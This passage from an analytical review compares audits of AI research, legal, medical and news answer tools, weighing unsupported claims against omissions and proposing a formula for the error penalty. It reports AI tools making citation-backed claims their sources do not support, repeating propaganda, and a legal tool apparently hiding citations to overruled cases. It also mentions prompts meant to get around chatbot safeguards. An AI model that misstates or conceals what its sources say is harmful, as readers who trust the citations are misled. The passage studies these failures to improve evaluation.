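| Sources | Characters shown | Cited claims supported | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% |
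| Search results | 800 | 55.4% | 39.2% |
| Search results | 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% |
| Original references | 400 | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Original references | 800 | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| Original references | 1,500 | 58.0% | 60.4% |

When the model used search results, showing it 1,500 characters instead of 400 raised support by 13.5 points and left recall almost unchanged. The average number of cited claims per report also rose, from 19.2 to 20.7, so the gain did not come from writing less. Roughly 12 of those claims were supported, up from 8.6, and 8.7 were unsupported, down from 10.6. Support rose by a similar amount as measured by a second judge, HHEM, from 43.8% to 60.7%. These scores exclude sentences without a citation, which made up more than half of all sentences.

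Recall stayed near 40% because the search found only 43% of the original references, and the model cited over 90% of those. Better search should therefore help, but Chaganti did not test an improved search system. Supplying the original references raised recall to only about 60%, so the model would still leave out many relevant papers even with a perfect search.

The extra text may help because it covers different material, since the first 400 characters of a paper are mostly the title and abstract. The study used one model and one kind of document, and nobody compared the judges' verdicts with human labels.

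Chaganti also tried correcting reports after the model wrote them, in a separate test with shorter reports and short excerpts. Dropping unsupported claims raised support from 43.7% to 68.9% but lowered citation recall from 38.5% to 26.7%. Rewriting the weak claims or giving them new citations had similar effects. These repairs traded recall for support, while longer excerpts raised support without lowering recall.

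### Searching until the evidence is found

An agentic system can also decide which sources to read. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe one that research groups can run on their own computers. The model searches a collection of papers, reads passages in full, and searches again if those passages are not enough. The researchers tested the system in October 2026 on 199 biology questions whose source papers were in the collection. The table compares it with the same models answering from memory, and with a simple system that gives the model the five best-matching abstracts.

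| Model and method | Answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, memory | 73.4% | 33.7% | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B, five abstracts | 25.1% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, agentic | 93.5% | 86.9% | 6.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, memory | 96.0% | 38.7% | 57.3% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, five abstracts | 50.2% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
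| Qwen3.8-27B, agentic | 92.5% | 87.4% | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, memory | 84.4% | 40.7% | 43.7% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, five abstracts | 12.6% | 10.1% | 2.5% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, agentic | 62.8% | 56.3% | 6.5% | 39.2% |

With all three models, the agentic system gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than answering from memory, so it scores better whatever the penalty for errors. Only Qwen3.6 answered more questions in total. Qwen3.8 answered slightly fewer, and gpt-oss-20b about a quarter fewer.

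The models answered fewer questions correctly with five abstracts than with none. The Qwen models often declined because the abstracts did not give the value they needed, even on questions they could have answered from memory. Most of gpt-oss-20b's losses occurred because it ended its turn without a final answer, which happened on 162 of the 199 questions. The result does not show that retrieval is harmful in general, because abstracts often omit the detail needed to answer a question, whereas the agentic system could read the full paper.

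The agentic system could also use the web. Without web access, the share of right answers fell to 70.4% for Qwen3.6, 66.3% for Qwen3.8 and 48.2% for gpt-oss-20b. Both Qwen models still did far better than when answering from memory, but for gpt-oss-20b the difference could be due to chance.

Correct answers were much more common than fully supported ones. Every claim had support in only 20% of Qwen3.6's agentic answers and 12% of Qwen3.8's, up from 6% and 2% with five abstracts. The judge compared each claim with one passage at a time, so it would reject a claim that needed support from two. Fischer and colleagues attribute most of the unsupported claims to this limitation. Their evidence is a test in which the system invented no references to papers in the collection, but a model can cite real papers and still make claims those papers do not support.

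A further test suggests that the system usually declines to answer when its evidence is missing. Fischer and colleagues removed the source papers for 50 questions and switched off web access. Of the questions each model had answered correctly with the papers present, Qwen3.6 declined 28 of 32, Qwen3.8 24 of 27 and gpt-oss-20b 16 of 20. Together, the three models gave only four wrong answers to these questions.

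This improvement came with slower answers. With web access, Qwen3.6 took an average of 67 seconds per question instead of 16, and Qwen3.8 took 157 instead of 8, though other users were sharing Qwen3.8's hardware.

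## What errors and omissions cost users of deployed products

The penalty weight, λ, should be high if readers act on unsupported claims that turn out to be false, and low if they catch such claims in time or would be worse informed without the answer. Audits of legal, medical and news products provide part of the evidence for choosing it, but most examined the answers rather than the people who read them.

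### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues preregistered 202 questions and put them to three commercial tools in spring 2024. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Of the rest, 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand, counting refusals and correct statements without a citation as incomplete.

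The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI tied for the lowest hallucination rate, at half of Westlaw's. But it searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, and it left most questions without a usable answer. Among complete answers, its hallucination rate was about the same as Westlaw's and, as Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* notes, more than twice that of Lexis+ AI.

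If an accurate answer earns one point, an incomplete one earns none and a hallucinated one loses λ points, Westlaw outscores Ask Practical Law AI only when λ is below about 1.4. Lexis+ AI scores highest at any penalty. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

These figures describe earlier versions of the products. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the language models behind all three products have changed since. Even so, in April 2026 LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* still relied on the 2024 audit. The test questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues do not present their rates as estimates for everyday legal work.

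### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes the company as saying that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first results came out, and the tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

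In its second reply, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the audit included kinds the company rarely or never sees. Two lawyers graded each test result, with a third to settle disagreements. The reply does not define accuracy, so the 90% is hard to compare with the audit's 42%, which excludes correct answers that lack a citation.

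LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower error rate, and that it promised sound linked citations, not perfection. It also used the audit as publicity in *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, claiming in the rest of the headline that its rate of accurate responses was more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product.

Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management, makes the most developed case for penalizing errors lightly in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* He argues that a single error rate lumps together mistakes of very different seriousness. A wrong reference in a correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer who opens the cited case will notice. A wrong sentence in an otherwise correct answer often contradicts the text around it. Dahn sees only entirely wrong answers as a serious risk, and he calls them quite rare.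 Before the launch, the company asked lawyers whether to release the tool or wait until it was perfect, and most wanted it immediately because they would check the primary sources anyway.

This argument depends on how many errors lawyers catch, and Dahn reports only what lawyers said they would do. Some of the errors in the audit would be hard to catch. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. The case is real and on topic, so a lawyer would have to read the holding to find the mistake. The tool also repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it suppresses citations to cases Westlaw has flagged as bad law, which would remove the links readers most need to check.

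Checking also takes time. Magesh and colleagues argue that having to verify every proposition undermines the tools' promised efficiency. Dahn accepts that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors, but says the tools still save hours by leading lawyers to the right sources sooner. Nobody in this exchange measured how much time the tools save once checking is included, or how many errors reached a client or a court.

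### Medical answers and their sources

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that writes medical questions, collects models' answers and tests whether the cited sources support each statement. According to a summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50–90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported.

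In a larger test in September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google and received an AI Overview for 96.4% of them (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors list what a good response to each question should and should not say.

The judge, a version of the HallOumi model that Oumi used in its own study, found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than the researchers. In a sample of 100 statements, they judged 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those and three of the other 33. The correction for judge errors described earlier then gives

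(0.471 − 3/33) / (51/67 − 3/33) ≈ 0.567

so about 56.7% of the cited statements had support. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews without any sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that advice.

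An overview's support rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for medical accuracy and completeness, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. On short questions the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06. Errors by the judge would hide part of any real relationship, but a strong one would probably still have shown up in more than 3,000 overviews. For these questions, penalizing unsupported claims would therefore do little to select medically better answers.

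Omissions were a larger problem than stated errors. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, although HealthBench's doctors had longer answers in mind. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for 11%.

These shares depend on penalty weights that the doctors set. One rubric awards 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. No item can count for more than 10 points either way, so the weights cannot reflect how much worse a fatal error is than an inconvenient one. Of the overviews for which doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% contained at least one.

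### News questions that chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. Each edition uses ten claims and three styles of prompt, which Euronews (2025) describes as a neutral question, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the change between August 2024 and August 2025 to a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions, but also began to draw on unreliable sites. The first and last rows below are calculated from the other two.

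| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Declined or did not address it | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Repeated it, of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard's headline reported that false claims had nearly doubled. Its press release also gave a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures and fell from 49% to 35%. Per 100 prompts, the chatbots gave 14 more correct refutations and repeated 17 more falsehoods. The change is therefore an improvement only if repeating a falsehood does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a refutation does good. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also reports that answering more prompts and searching the web made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. The broader failure rate is itself flawed because declining a malicious prompt may be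 the right response.

Two single months are weak evidence of a trend, since NewsGuard chooses new claims for each edition. In June 2025, NewsGuard found false information in 94 of 330 responses (28%). Its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% for July, a month before the 35%. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives just over 28% for January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the test in May but published no rate in its public summary. The fall in refusals is easier to believe, as they were already down to 5% in July 2025. NewsGuard sells its data to AI developers as a safeguard, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

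Penalizing unsupported claims would not prevent many of these errors, because a falsehood copied accurately from a propaganda site counts as supported. Preventing those errors requires choosing better sources.

Other tests confirm that answering every question can lead to many errors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 questions. It was completely right on 28% of them and completely wrong on 57%. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.

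Whether users are better off when a chatbot declines to answer depends on what they read instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages left them unchallenged more often than the results below them did.

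The test was lenient towards search engines. A results page passed if even one relevant link was accurate, whether or not a user would have opened it. The chatbots' advantage is therefore probably real for questions like these. A chatbot that declined such a question would, on average, send its user to a worse source, while a search engine that dropped its summary would leave the user with a better one. Microsoft's Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

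### How readers treat citations

A 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, cited by Agnoli and colleagues, found that people who see an AI search summary click on fewer search results and rarely open the pages the summary cites. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, found that people trusted chatbot answers more when they included citations, whether the citations were relevant or random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

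Professionals may behave differently. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references reassured them, and one chose Perplexity because it lists its sources. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a randomized study in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when each claim was linked to a guideline. Higher trust helps only if the links are sound, and neither result shows how many bad links a doctor would catch. Patients are in a weaker position because, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out, they may lack the time, language skills, database access or medical knowledge to check a source, and they face that task only after they already have a convenient answer.

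People also do not necessarily prefer well-supported answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang found that the search assistants whose answers people judged more useful tended to have weaker citation support. They suggested that statements copied closely from web pages are easy to support but not always relevant to the question. Their comparison covered four early products, so it is weak evidence about today's. The 2026 medical audit comes close to a retest, but it compared support with doctors' criteria instead of users' opinions, and found no relationship. A proper retest would have users rate current products' answers and check the same answers for support.

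### Hidden errors or worse sources

The argument for penalizing unsupported claims heavily is that readers cannot see which claims lack support. A citation makes an unsupported sentence more convincing, and most readers of a search summary will never open the source. Even a New York lawyer, whose profession is supposed to check sources, filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Dahn replies that the lawyer had not read any of the cases. That is true, but it also shows that people who have a duty to check don't always do so.

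Those who favour a light penalty reply that withholding an answer can also harm users. A person with a health question or a rumour to check will look somewhere else, and NPR's comparison suggests that the alternative can be worse. Omissions can also be as hard to notice as errors. A patient who never reads a warning does not know it is missing, just as the airline's traveller may not know that the dog needs a microchip. The argument from hidden harm therefore counts against silently deleting claims as well as against making them up, though it counts less against openly reporting a gap.

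Both sides rely on facts about users that an operator could measure. Suppose that a share *f* of unsupported claims is false and that readers catch a share *d* of the false ones before acting on them. Let *G* be how much better off a correctly informed reader is than one who had to look elsewhere, and *H* how much worse off a misled reader is. If unsupported claims that happen to be true count for nothing either way, and checking takes no time, then

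λ = *f* (1 − *d*) *H* / *G*

In an invented example, 30% of unsupported claims are false, and being misled does 20 times as much harm as being correctly informed does good. If lawyers catch 95% of the false claims, λ is 0.3, and the tool should state any claim that is at least 23% likely to be supported. If patients catch only 10%, λ is 5.4 and the threshold rises to 84%. Only the checking differs between the two cases. λ is lower when users have poor alternatives to the tool, because the answer is then more valuable relative to the harm of being misled.

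Less is known about *d* than about the other quantities. Researchers could measure it in law by planting errors in the answers that lawyers receive and counting how many remain in the finished memo, while recording the time spent on checking. This would directly test Dahn's central claim. The same experiment with patients would show how many notice advice that the cited pages do not contain.

Measuring *G* and *H* requires a comparison with what people do when they get no answer, which none of the product audits observed. An operator could randomly withhold some low-stakes answers, track where users go next and grade what they learn there. For health questions, a first step would be to score the ordinary search results with the same doctors' rubrics used for the overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that those results came from slightly more credible pages, but did not test whether a reader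 would find the warnings missing from the overviews there.
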